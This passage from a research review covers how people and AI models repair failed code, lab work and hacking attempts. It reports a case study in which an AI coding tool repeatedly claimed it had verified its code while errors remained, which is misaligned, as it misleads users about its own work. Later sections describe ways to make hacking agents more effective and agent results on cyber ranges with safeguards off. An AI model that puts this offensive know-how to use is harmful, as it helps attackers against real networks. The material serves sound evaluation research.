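Training in debugging methods also has uneven effects. Nine elementary school students took an eight-week Python course that included explicit lessons on debugging strategies. Some adopted the strategies and used them successfully, though with signs of mental overload. Others mostly relied on expert-like strategies of their own, and a third group never understood what the taught strategies were for and eventually gave up. Across studies of ways to improve debugging, systematic instruction came a close second to better debugging tools, which give people more information about what a program is doing.

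Generic advice from an AI model, such as to change one thing at a time, would therefore probably give a complete beginner little uplift. A model that can explain the particular artifact and suggest likely causes of a fault supplies the knowledge that the naval novices lacked, but only experiments with AI can show whether beginners can use that help.

### Applying the results outside programming

The technicians' results show that training in fault location matters for physical equipment as well as for software. However, broken electronic equipment once worked, as did the COBOL sales program before Vessey removed a line, so a technician can assume that the design is sound and look for the part that has changed. A new program or laboratory plan from an AI model may never have worked, so the person repairing it has to consider that the whole approach is wrong. In experiments with seeded bugs,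 every artifact is a near miss by design and the researchers know that a small correction exists, so nobody has to decide whether the artifact is worth repairing.

Slow feedback should increase the time lost to poor hypothesis testing. If a failure has five equally likely causes, a person who tests them one at a time will need three tests on average. Someone who can first exclude three of the causes using evidence they already have, as Vessey's programmers could have done with the printout, needs only 1.5. In software this saves a minute or two. If each test takes two days, as it can in biology, it saves three days and a batch of materials, and the shotgun approach becomes impractical.

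Randomness makes faults in laboratory work harder to diagnose. A program with a logic error usually fails the same way every time, but a sound laboratory procedure can fail because of contamination or a handling mistake. The students in *Common sense computing (episode 4)* already allowed for such unpredictability in their everyday troubleshooting. Trying again is of little use with most program errors but makes more sense in the laboratory. However, a person who blames bad luck may repeat a procedure that could never have worked.

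The finding that faults are easy to fix once found is the least likely to transfer to laboratory work. Replacing a line of code takes no physical skill, and a technician can often swap a faulty part for a working one, but someone in a laboratory may know which step failed and still lack the hands-on skill to do it better. New procedures can also contain several faults, whereas each version of Vessey's program had one. When there are two faults, correctly repairing one may make no visible difference, so a novice may conclude that the guess was wrong, undo the repair and try something else.

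## Experiments on people repairing AI-written code

Experiments have found that an AI assistant can supply the specific knowledge novices lack when they repair a program, but can also lead them to look for a fault that isn't there. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the model is, how the person uses it, and whether anything other than the model shows that a fix has failed.

### Repairs checked by a program prover

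*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised debugging study in which software checked every proposed fix mathematically. Participants worked in Eiffel, a programming language that lets programmers formally state what each routine must achieve. The checker, AutoProof, tries to prove that the code meets these statements and lists any it cannot prove. Participants could therefore learn whether a fix worked without relying on a few test cases or the AI model's opinion.

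Of 29 volunteers, 25 took part. Ten worked with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 15 worked without AI. The four who did not attend were all in the AI group. Everyone had up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs. In the easiest, a function meant to remove the minus sign from a number left it in place. In the hardest, a search through a sorted list failed to narrow its range properly and could run forever. Both groups could read a tutorial for the checker, but neither could use a search engine.

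The group without AI solved more of the programs. Its minimum, median and maximum scores were all higher than the AI group's, and it submitted fewer wrong solutions. The model seemed to save some time on the easier programs, but nobody in the AI group solved the hardest one.

The results varied with programming experience. Among participants with less than five years of it, those who had the model solved clearly more than those who didn't. Among participants with five years or more, those without the model did somewhat better. Programmers with long Eiffel experience seemed to gain the most from the model, although unaided scores varied too widely for a firm comparison. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model helped complete novices with simple bugs and helped Eiffel experts reach a solution faster, while most others did as well or better without it. Even the "complete novices" had some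 programming experience and knew basic Eiffel, because the study required both.

These results are weak evidence. Dividing ten people by experience leaves only a few in each category, so Huang and colleagues avoided detailed statistics. They also didn't balance the two groups by experience, so the control group may have done better partly because it had stronger programmers. GPT-4o mini was a small model even by 2025 standards, and it had no access to the checker.

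The checker also gave the control group unusually good help. It flagged every failed fix and identified the faulty routine and the condition it violated. A model can help less here than where people must notice and locate failures unaided.

### The hallucination loop

The roughly 50 hours of session recordings show how the model could do harm. In what Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop, the model gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis of the fault. The user tries the suggested fix, the checker rejects it, and the user keeps adjusting it or asks the model to try again, without reconsidering where the fault is. This typically happened with the two hardest programs, for which the model could not produce a correct fix.

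How much a wrong suggestion reduces the user's chance of success depends on how soon they abandon it. Suppose someone has time for ten rounds of repair, and each round spent on the real fault has a 20% chance of success. If they spend all ten on the real fault, they succeed 89% of the time. This falls to 59% if they spend the first six rounds on a wrong suggestion, but only to 83% if they drop it after two.

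Experts probably drop wrong suggestions sooner. In the AI group, experienced programmers sent an average of 4.9 prompts and used the model's output 0.9 times, while less experienced programmers sent 25 prompts and used its output ten times. Huang and colleagues suggest that long practice in reading and correcting code helps experts spot bad advice. This fits Vessey's finding that experts gave up wrong guesses more readily. A novice who tries a bad suggestion may also be unsure whether the idea was wrong or they carried it out badly. However, the experts may have sent fewer prompts simply because they needed less help.

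Users can also fail to use a correct fix the model gives them. One participant pasted the hardest program into the chat and received a list of supposed problems, some irrelevant, with several possible fixes. The participant tried the fixes one by one, became frustrated and gave up before reaching the correct one. An evaluator who checked only whether the reply contained a correct fix would have passed the reply, even though it did not help this user.

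The most successful participants gave the model both the code and the checker's output, evaluated its suggestions and applied only some of them. Those who tried each suggestion in turn, or who steered the model towards their own early theory, almost never got a working fix directly and often quit.

### Correct advice that saved little time

Correct advice doesn't always help either. In *Not the Silver Bullet* (2024), Santos and Becker asked 106 first-year computing students to fix six short C programs that would not compile. For each program, a student saw either the compiler's ordinary error message, an explanation by GPT-4 or an explanation written by one of the researchers. GPT-4 found the right fix every time and printed the whole corrected program.

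Even so, students were faster with GPT-4's explanations than with the ordinary compiler messages on only one of the six programs, by a median of 29 seconds, and on another they were about 15 seconds slower. On four programs, they were fastest with the handwritten explanations, which quoted the faulty line and suggested a change. When the fault was a missing bracket, these explanations saved about two minutes compared with the compiler's message. Santos and Becker conclude that a useful message has to do more than contain the right solution.

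The students could not ask GPT-4 follow-up questions, so the trial tested a single explanation rather than a repair loop. They also already knew from the compiler that the program was broken. Both facts limit what the trial can show about current assistants, which can discuss an error or correct the file.

A later pilot suggests that more focused help suits beginners better. Kurniawan, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Novice Debuggers*, gave ten undergraduates an assistant that could highlight suspicious lines, offer hints and run tests. The students rated the tests and highlighting most useful. This fits the evidence that locating faults is the hard part for beginners, but the pilot had no control group, so it can't show how much the highlighting improved their repairs.

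### Why beginners' follow-up prompts fail

People who can't edit code themselves have to repair it by writing another prompt. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how 80 students who had taken one programming course did this. Each student saw a few example inputs with the correct outputs and described in words a function that would produce those outputs. An early OpenAI model wrote code from the description, and the system tested the code and showed the student the results. The student could then revise the description or give up.

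In one problem, the function had to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. One student described the calculation correctly, but the code failed some tests because its answers had too many decimal places. The student noticed this, added an instruction to shorten them to two places, and succeeded on the second attempt.

Lucchetti and colleagues call such a piece of information a clue. For each problem, experienced teachers listed the clues that successful descriptions tended to contain, then tracked which ones each student added or removed. Students' final descriptions succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. Some of the incomplete descriptions succeeded only because the function's name revealed the missing clue.

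Some students got stuck in a cycle, with each revision leading back to a failure they had already seen. They eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students who did not get into a cycle. Most descriptions in these cycles were missing a clue, but three-quarters of the edits only reworded, expanded or trimmed the existing text. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a cycle, 33 did so by adding a clue or giving more detail about an existing one.

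Many students and teachers had blamed failed prompts on a lack of technical vocabulary. To test this, Lucchetti and colleagues swapped terms in the students' descriptions, for example replacing "integers" with "whole numbers", and gave the edited descriptions to two newer models. Some imprecise words made the results worse, such as "print" where the function should "return" a value, but replacing students' loose terms with standard ones brought no reliable improvement. More than better vocabulary, beginners needed to work out from a failed test which fact they had left out, which is like locating a fault in a program, except that the fault is in the prompt.

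Repeated failure also leads people to give up. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) covers 120 students from the same experiment. They gave up on 340 problems, and in 70 of these cases the model had returned the same code after the student edited the prompt.

The model in this experiment received only the student's latest description, not the failed tests or earlier attempts. A current assistant can read the test results and would probably add the rounding itself. Better models should therefore prevent many of these failures, but they can't supply a fact that only the user knows.

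### Losing practice at repair

People normally get better at repairing code by fixing their own mistakes, and an AI assistant can take away some of that practice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. Half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the group without AI had encountered more errors and had to resolve them alone.

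Four people in the AI group repeatedly asked the assistant to troubleshoot or check their code. They took 31 minutes on average and scored 24% on the quiz. Another four had the assistant write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences between them may partly explain these results. But the first approach, which was the slowest and had the lowest quiz scores, most resembles a novice's repair loop, in which the person passes errors to the model without trying to understand them.

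Losing practice at repair hardly matters if a person uses a reliable model for one short task. It could matter in a trial that lasts for weeks, because the control group may get better at repair while the AI group remains dependent on the model. If a fault then arises that the model can't fix, the AI group may be less able to fix it than the control group.

One pilot for this trial also suggests how much of a model's advantage can come from fixing trivial errors. Among its 20 participants, 90% of those with AI finished both tasks within 35 minutes, compared with 60% of those without. Several people in the control group lost time on basic syntax unrelated to the new library. Shen and Tamkin therefore gave everyone syntax hints in the main trial, where all 26 people with AI finished the second task, as did 22 of the 26 without. The gap fell from 30 percentage points to 15. The pilot was so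 small that this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if the model had mainly been fixing near misses that a short list of hints could also fix.

### Experts correcting AI output

Experienced programmers also lose time to AI output that almost works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, completed 246 real tasks. The researchers decided at random whether each task allowed AI, and those that allowed it took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

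The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions from their main AI tool and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. More than half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and solving it without AI.

AI was more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer who had never written a particular kind of test got a working solution on their third prompt. The same person can be an expert in one part of a project and close to a novice in another, and gain from AI only in the unfamiliar part. Uplift trials that classify people by degrees or years of experience would miss this.

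METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off.

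In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people in the no-AI control group used AI anyway.

### Agents that test their own work

In most of these studies, the user ran the code and reported failures to the model. Current agents can do both themselves, so users no longer have to do the steps that give novices the most trouble. If the agent does all the repair, the user's skill should matter less.

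*Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports a trial in which five of its own authors tried to reproduce published results with and without an agent running GPT-5.4. The agent completed 19 of its 25 runs with no human help after setup. Unaided sessions lasted about 2.1 times as long, and five of the 25 reached the three-hour limit, which no session with the agent did.

The researchers also compared how people and the agent dealt with obstacles such as missing files or software that would not install. In 39 cases, a person and the agent met the same kind of obstacle on the same paper. The agent recovered more fully in 11 of these cases, the person did in 6, and they did equally well in 22. This comparison overstates how well the agent recovers, because it leaves out the runs in which the agent needed human help.

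All five participants had a master's degree in data science, so the trial did not test novices. Their training can't have contributed much to the repairs in the 19 runs without intervention, but it may have helped them judge whether the reproduced result was right.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of skill more directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page, following a precise list of rules. Some had an agent that edited their files, while the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets. With the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming built more accurate pages. With the agent, nearly everyone scored highly and prior knowledge made no clear difference.

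The agent removed the novices' disadvantage on the original task but not the difference in understanding. Agent users could answer far fewer questions about their own code than chatbot users, and those with less prior knowledge understood the least. When all the students then had to add features without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and it did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the better code it had started with.

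In another experiment, more skilled participants still did better, even though they never saw any code. For *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students built small web applications by writing prompts, testing the results and asking for changes. Success correlated at 0.39 with scores on a computer science test and at 0.29 with scores for writing. Separately, these scores account for about 15% and 8% of the variation in success between students. Computer science knowledge still predicted success after the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability.

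The difference between the two experiments probably comes from what the students had to specify. Balepur and colleagues gave students written rules, which some pasted into the prompt. In the experiment by Thorgeirsson and colleagues, students looked at sample applications and had to describe for themselves what the agent should build, then notice where the result differed from the sample. An agent can repair code that crashes, but it can't detect that it has built the wrong thing if the user's description was incomplete.

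The evidence about people with no programming background comes mainly from case studies and surveys. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a woman with no software experience built and corrected an application for managing school trips, even though the AI tool made significant mistakes. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes four rounds of testing and prompting that produced a nearly faultless application. In every round, the tool reported that it had verified its code, but the users found remaining errors by trying the application. Both cases are single successes without a control group, so they show that such repair is possible but not how often it works.

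Many users doubt they could work without the agent's help. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 people who build software by prompting, 46% of the non-developers said they never code any other way. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed students who had built projects with coding agents. Of these students, 58% thought they could notice when an agent departed from their instructions, but only 36% thought they could judge whether its code was correct, and 55% did not believe they could debug an error without help.

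Agents therefore make the user's skill matter less when a failure produces an error message or breaks a test the agent can run. They help less when the user has to recognise the failure. Someone with no training can click through a school-trips application and see that a name is missing from a list, but may be unable to tell that a calculation, or a plan for work outside the computer, contains a mistake the agent has also missed.

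## Tests of AI models repairing their own failures

Automated repair tests use software in place of a human user. The software runs the model's program, returns any error or failed test to the model, asks for a corrected version, and repeats this a fixed number of times. These tests do not measure uplift, because nobody attempts the task without the model. They do show how much a first-attempt score understates what a model can do with reliable feedback, and which steps still benefit from a skilled user.

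### Early models and poor explanations

In 2023, models were bad at explaining their own failures, which limited what they gained from repair. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) divided repair into stages. After a program failed its tests, a model explained the failure in words, and a model then used the explanation to write a new version. The researchers could therefore replace the source of the explanation without changing anything else.

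When GPT-4 repaired its own programs, it did about as well as when it spent the same number of attempts writing new ones. The test used 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems. When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each once, it succeeded 1.05 times as often as when it wrote the same total number of programs from scratch. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it did slightly worse than with programs written from scratch. A larger set of drafts is more likely to include one close enough to working for a repair to succeed.

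Human explanations helped GPT-4 repair its failed programs much more than its own explanations did. Sixteen programmers explained the faults in 40 of these programs. GPT-4's corrections passed the tests 53% of the time with the human explanations and 33% with its own. The rates were 62% and 43% on the easiest problems, and 15% and 4% on the hardest. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

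A test of GPT-4 alone could therefore underestimate what an expert can do with it, especially on hard problems. A novice who could only paste in the error message would not have had the expert's advantage. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long the programmers took, so the experiment cannot show whether explaining a fault was quicker than writing the program by hand.

The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's feedback on its own output from external feedback, such as the result of running a program. External feedback can reveal errors that the model would not recognise. The loop in the GPT-4 experiment used both kinds. The tests reliably detected failures, but GPT-4 often misjudged the cause.

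### What newer models gain from repair

Arimbur tested seven models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, and all of them gained from repair without any human explanation. Over four rounds, their success rates rose by 16 to 30 percentage points on one set of short programming problems and by 5 to 17 points on another, HumanEval. The first two rounds produced 76–95% of the improvement.

Repairs worked more often when the error message revealed more about the fault. On HumanEval, the models eventually fixed about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name, which the message identifies. They fixed about 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of failures in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. A wrong answer doesn't show where the fault is, so the model has to find it.

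Some of the first-attempt failures had little to do with programming ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies included reasoning that occasionally interfered with the software that extracted the program. In a trial on 50 harder contest problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at the first attempt and eight after repair. Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the contest's rules for how a program must read its input and print its answer. The first-attempt score alone would therefore have understated the model's programming ability.

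Four of the models also made five independent attempts at each HumanEval problem. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 80% of the problems this way and 77% with repair. Two stronger models did better with repair, by 2 and 4 percentage points, and the fourth did equally well with both. The independent attempts were sampled more randomly than the repairs, which may account for part of these differences.

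Verma used the same random setting for fresh attempts and repairs, and added a placebo in which the model saw its failed program and was told only that it was wrong. The smallest model solved 75% of problems within eight fresh attempts, but 69% when it saw its failed program with either the placebo or the real test output. Seeing the failed program therefore lowered the success rate, and the content of the feedback made no measurable difference. The drop was smaller for models with better first attempts. At 7 billion parameters, still small by current standards, fresh attempts and repairs were statistically tied.

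Other researchers disagree about the value of the feedback's content. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that covers repair loops, cites another placebo-controlled study of small models, which attributes the benefit to what a failing test reveals. Neither experiment settles the question for current models, which write much better first drafts and can make more use of an error report.

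A small study of GPT-5 suggests that specific feedback helps a strong model. Parvez, Imran and Pallab (2026), in *DEPRO*, first asked it to debug 100 programs that contestants had submitted to the programming website Codeforces. It needed 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 3.7 for the contestants. The researchers then chose 13 of the harder programs, which had each taken GPT-5 between two and eight attempts, and built a loop that produced its own feedback. GPT-5 wrote a slow but simple program for the same problem. Software ran this program and the faulty one on many inputs until their answers differed, then gave GPT-5 the input that exposed the fault.

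With this help, GPT-5 fixed all 13 programs in 64% fewer attempts. Part of the improvement may be luck, because cases chosen for having gone badly tend to go better the next time. The loop also depends on the slow program being correct. Still, the result shows that a model can sometimes create a feedback signal the user lacks, when a computer can run a slow method of getting the right answer. A laboratory plan can't be checked this way, so the model would have to wait for someone to carry out the work.

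### Fixing a program or rewriting it

A model asked to repair a program may replace it instead. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected about 3,000 submissions by seven Codeforces users and matched faulty programs with the same user's later working version. They kept only pairs that shared at least 60% of their lines, so that each human correction was a repair rather than a new approach. Most of these faulty programs were near misses in the sense used here.

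For 356 of the faulty programs, the models then had two separate tasks: fix the program while changing as few lines as possible, and solve the problem from scratch without seeing the faulty program. Across all 356, GPT-5.1 succeeded about 89% of the time when fixing and 96% when starting from scratch. For GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, the figures were about 76% and 90%. When the human author's correction was very small, the models' fixes still usually changed more lines than the author's had.

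The models were told to change little and that they would lose points for every changed line, which probably explains part of the gap. A more elaborate prompt that demanded minimal changes lowered GPT-5.1's success further, to about 84%. The models also had only one try, and they knew the type of failure but not the input that had caused it. Solutions to some of the problems may have been in their training data, which would favour writing from scratch. The experiment therefore measures the effect of insisting on a small correction as much as any weakness at debugging.

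Even so, a near miss matters less if the model can produce a working replacement as easily as it can correct the output. In the 115 cases where the human author had changed the program least, GPT-5.1 fixed 95% of the programs and solved 93% of the problems without seeing the program, so having an almost correct program barely helped. In the 60 cases where the author had changed the most, GPT-5.1 did worse with the program (83%) than without it (97%).

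For a model like this, carefully sorting failed programs into near misses and failures of approach may reveal little about what a second attempt would achieve. The success rate of fresh attempts would be a better guide. One program can also have a much better chance of being fixed than another that looks equally broken, because it may come from a problem the model usually solves and the other from a problem it never solves.

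Near misses matter more when a failed output is hard to replace. Someone halfway through a laboratory procedure loses work by switching to a new one, which may need different materials. A rewrite can also discard parts that the user has already tested. In software, a user with good tests can rerun them on the new version and lose little. Without those tests, they have to take the whole new version on trust.

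### Declines over several turns

Repair in a chat depends on the model using what the user adds later, and many models do this badly. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks in two ways. The model either received the whole instruction at once or got it from a simulated user who began with the general question and added one fact or condition in each later message. The tasks included writing code, solving simple mathematics problems and summarising documents.

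Every model did worse when the instruction came in pieces, by an average of 39%. When the models received all the pieces together in a list, they scored 95% as well as on the original instruction, so the pieces themselves explain little of the drop. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a complete answer too early, and then relied on that answer after new information contradicted it.

Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared a model's best and worst runs. Its best runs were only 16% worse when the instruction came in pieces, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one that includes everything learned so far. Repeating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still below the 93%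 it reached when it received all the information at the start.

This experiment did not test repair directly, because the later messages added requirements and did not report failures. But people working with a model often do both together. In the study by Lucchetti and colleagues, for example, students learned from a failed test that they had left something out of their description. Someone who discovers a task's requirements this way, one failure at a time, has much the same conversation as the simulated user. An evaluator who writes one complete, expert prompt may therefore overstate how well the model would serve a novice, even if the evaluator allows no retries.

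Newer models still do worse when an instruction is given gradually rather than all at once. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the decline depended on the model and the task, and the models that did best with a complete instruction did not always do best with a gradual one. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of question answering, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but still lost an average of 5.4 points when the question came in pieces.

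Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They took finished conversations, replaced all the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 64% of them at least one replacement led to a better final answer. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some would have helped by chance, but in a check with one small model the gain was larger than that from simply rerunning the conversation. A single bad reply can apparently spoil some conversations.

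Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions that patients had asked. GPT-5's answers scored 75 out of 100 on the first question and 59 by the third. Later questions may be harder, so this comparison cannot separate their difficulty from the effect of a longer conversation.

An agent that receives the whole task at the start and tests its own work should avoid much of this decline, because the later messages it receives contain test results and no new requirements. It can still stick with a bad first attempt, as Verma's small models did. The best way to retry may be to start over but use what the failure revealed. The most successful method in an experiment on hacking agents did something similar.

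### Hacking agents that learn from failed runs

Hacking suits automated repair because success is usually easy to recognize. Researchers often test hacking ability with puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The software that runs the puzzle can check an agent's answer at once and report whether it is correct.

Wei and colleagues built their agent on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, and used three sets of puzzles. InterCode CTF has 100 puzzles from a contest for high school students. The researchers removed ten that could not be solved and used 54 for development and 36 for testing. NYU CTF has 200 puzzles from a university's annual contest, and Cybench has 40 from four other contests. The agent had no help from people or stronger models.

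The researchers then compared five ways an attacker could use a little computing power to improve the agent. The agent could make more independent attempts, work longer on each attempt, revise its prompt after each failure, train further on its own successful runs, or redesign its own workflow. The budget was eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Those eight hours cost less than $36 at the time.

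The unimproved agent solved 58% of the InterCode test puzzles in a single attempt, or about 21 of 36. The best method raised this to 29 or more, a relative gain of more than 40%. This comparison favours the improved agent, because it had several attempts at each puzzle and the unimproved agent had one. But revising the prompt also did better than the same number of plain retries, so the gain did not come only from extra attempts.

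A plain retry starts from the same prompt and can easily run into the same dead end. In the better method, the model first read the record of its latest failed run and the changes it had already made to the prompt. It then added new guidance to the puzzle description and started a new run with an otherwise empty memory. This took only one extra call to the model per attempt. Wei and colleagues attribute the advantage to a more efficient search, because the model could learn from failed strategies. The empty memory may also have helped, since the model kept the lesson without continuing from its failed work.

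Letting the agent work for longer also helped, but it sometimes repeated one command without making progress, and extra time does little for an agent that cannot tell it is stuck. Longer runs and plain retries both improved results on all three sets of puzzles, though each further increase helped less. The evidence for the advantage of revising the prompt comes only from the 36 InterCode puzzles, and high school puzzles are very different from a real attack. The model is also old, so the study is better evidence about testing methods than about current danger.

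The researchers compared their approach with earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a joint report on OpenAI's o1 by the British and American AI safety institutes. The table shows how many separate attempts each evaluation allowed, as of May 2025.

| Evaluation | Separate attempts per puzzle | Prompt revised after failure |
|---|---|---|
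| OpenAI on o3 and o4-mini | 12 | No |
| Anthropic on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | No |
| British and American institutes on o1 | 10 | No |
| Original InterCode CTF study | 1 | No |
| Original NYU CTF study | 5 | No |
| Original Cybench study | 3 | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 10 | Yes |

These differences make the scores hard to compare. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a puzzle in each independent attempt has a 14% chance of solving it within three attempts, 46% within twelve and 79% within thirty. None of the earlier evaluations let an agent use one failed attempt to prepare for the next. The report on o1 did vary how long the agent could work within an attempt, up to 100 rounds of interaction, so it could correct mistakes as it worked.

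### When a failed attempt cannot be undone

A true retry starts from the same place as the first attempt. Wei and colleagues call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can restore it to its original condition or has several identical copies. One example is an encrypted file on the attacker's own computer, because a wrong guess changes nothing. In a stateful environment, earlier actions have lasting effects. For example, a live system may lock an account or block a visitor after several failures, and the attacker can't reset it.

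The relevant score depends on whether the environment can be reset. An attacker who can reset it needs only one success in many attempts. Otherwise, Wei and colleagues count a single run, and the attacker cannot retry or revise prompts between runs. The attacker can still practise beforehand by training the model or improving the agent's workflow on similar puzzles, but practice used much more computing power for the same gain. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two kinds of environment separately.

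Many real tasks fall between the two. An agent can correct mistakes within a single run unless they trigger a defence. If one organisation shuts out an attacker, the attacker may be able to start again with another, having learned something from the first.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute show that the measured improvement between two versions of a model can depend on how many attempts the score allows. The institute tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that it can reset after each run. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one such network in three of ten runs, and a newer version did so in six. For an attacker with one try, the newer version would double the probability of success, from 30% to 60%. For an attacker who could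 reset the network and make three independent tries, the probability of at least one success would rise from about 66% to 94%, a factor of about 1.4.

The earlier calculation for chains of steps also applies here. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the early version would have completed each one about 96% of the time and the newer version about 98%, counting steps where the model made a mistake and then corrected it. An evaluator who tested single steps could easily miss this difference of two percentage points, even though it doubled the success rate of the whole attack.

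### The institute's hardest network

By December 2026, the strongest models no longer needed separate retries even on the AI Security Institute's most difficult range. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left any way in, so an agent had to find a route nobody had planned, whereas capture-the-flag puzzles always have an intended solution.

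OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every run.

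A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty, so twelve straight successes do not prove that the model always succeeds. But even at that rate, an attacker would usually need only one run, so the number of separate attempts hardly affects the score for this network. An agent can make many repairs in a run of more than five hours, so the score for its first run already includes the effect of repeated repairs.

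The model needed no help during a run, so a novice and an expert who started the same agent on this network should get similar results. If novices could not break in by themselves, nearly all of the novice's success would be uplift. The institute did not test this, because its evaluation had no human participants. It also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from assisting with attacks, so the results show what the model can do without them rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

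The test was easier than a real attack because a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching the network. Without a security team, the model could make mistakes on Zero Energy and carry on. Real defenders may notice a clumsy attempt and shut the attacker out before it can repair the mistake. The model's perfect record therefore doesn't show how often it would succeed against a network whose defenders respond.

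Another evaluation suggests that models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, even though it had broken into the institute's hardened network, so the two evaluators' targets probably differed in difficulty.

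The comparison also shows the limits of testing short tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of Irregular's simulated network attacks but in none of its runs on Zero Energy. Its high score on separate tasks was a poor predictor of whether it could get through a whole network, where it had to choose each step itself and recover from choices that failed.

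## Laboratory trials with novices

In a laboratory, unlike in software, someone has to carry out each repair by hand. The largest published test of how much AI models help beginners with such work is the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. Participants could keep retrying, so the results reflect repeated rounds of repair as well as first attempts.

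### How the Active Site trial worked

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques they would need. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. Participants took a four-hour course on using AI models, and the researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked, and only four of them later reported occasionally using AI for the study.

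Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Three core tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials: keeping cells alive over several generations, assembling two pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later exercise in measuring a genetic sample.

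The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to find a procedure, figure out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask staff or anyone online for help. When an attempt failed, they had to work out why, alone or with a model.

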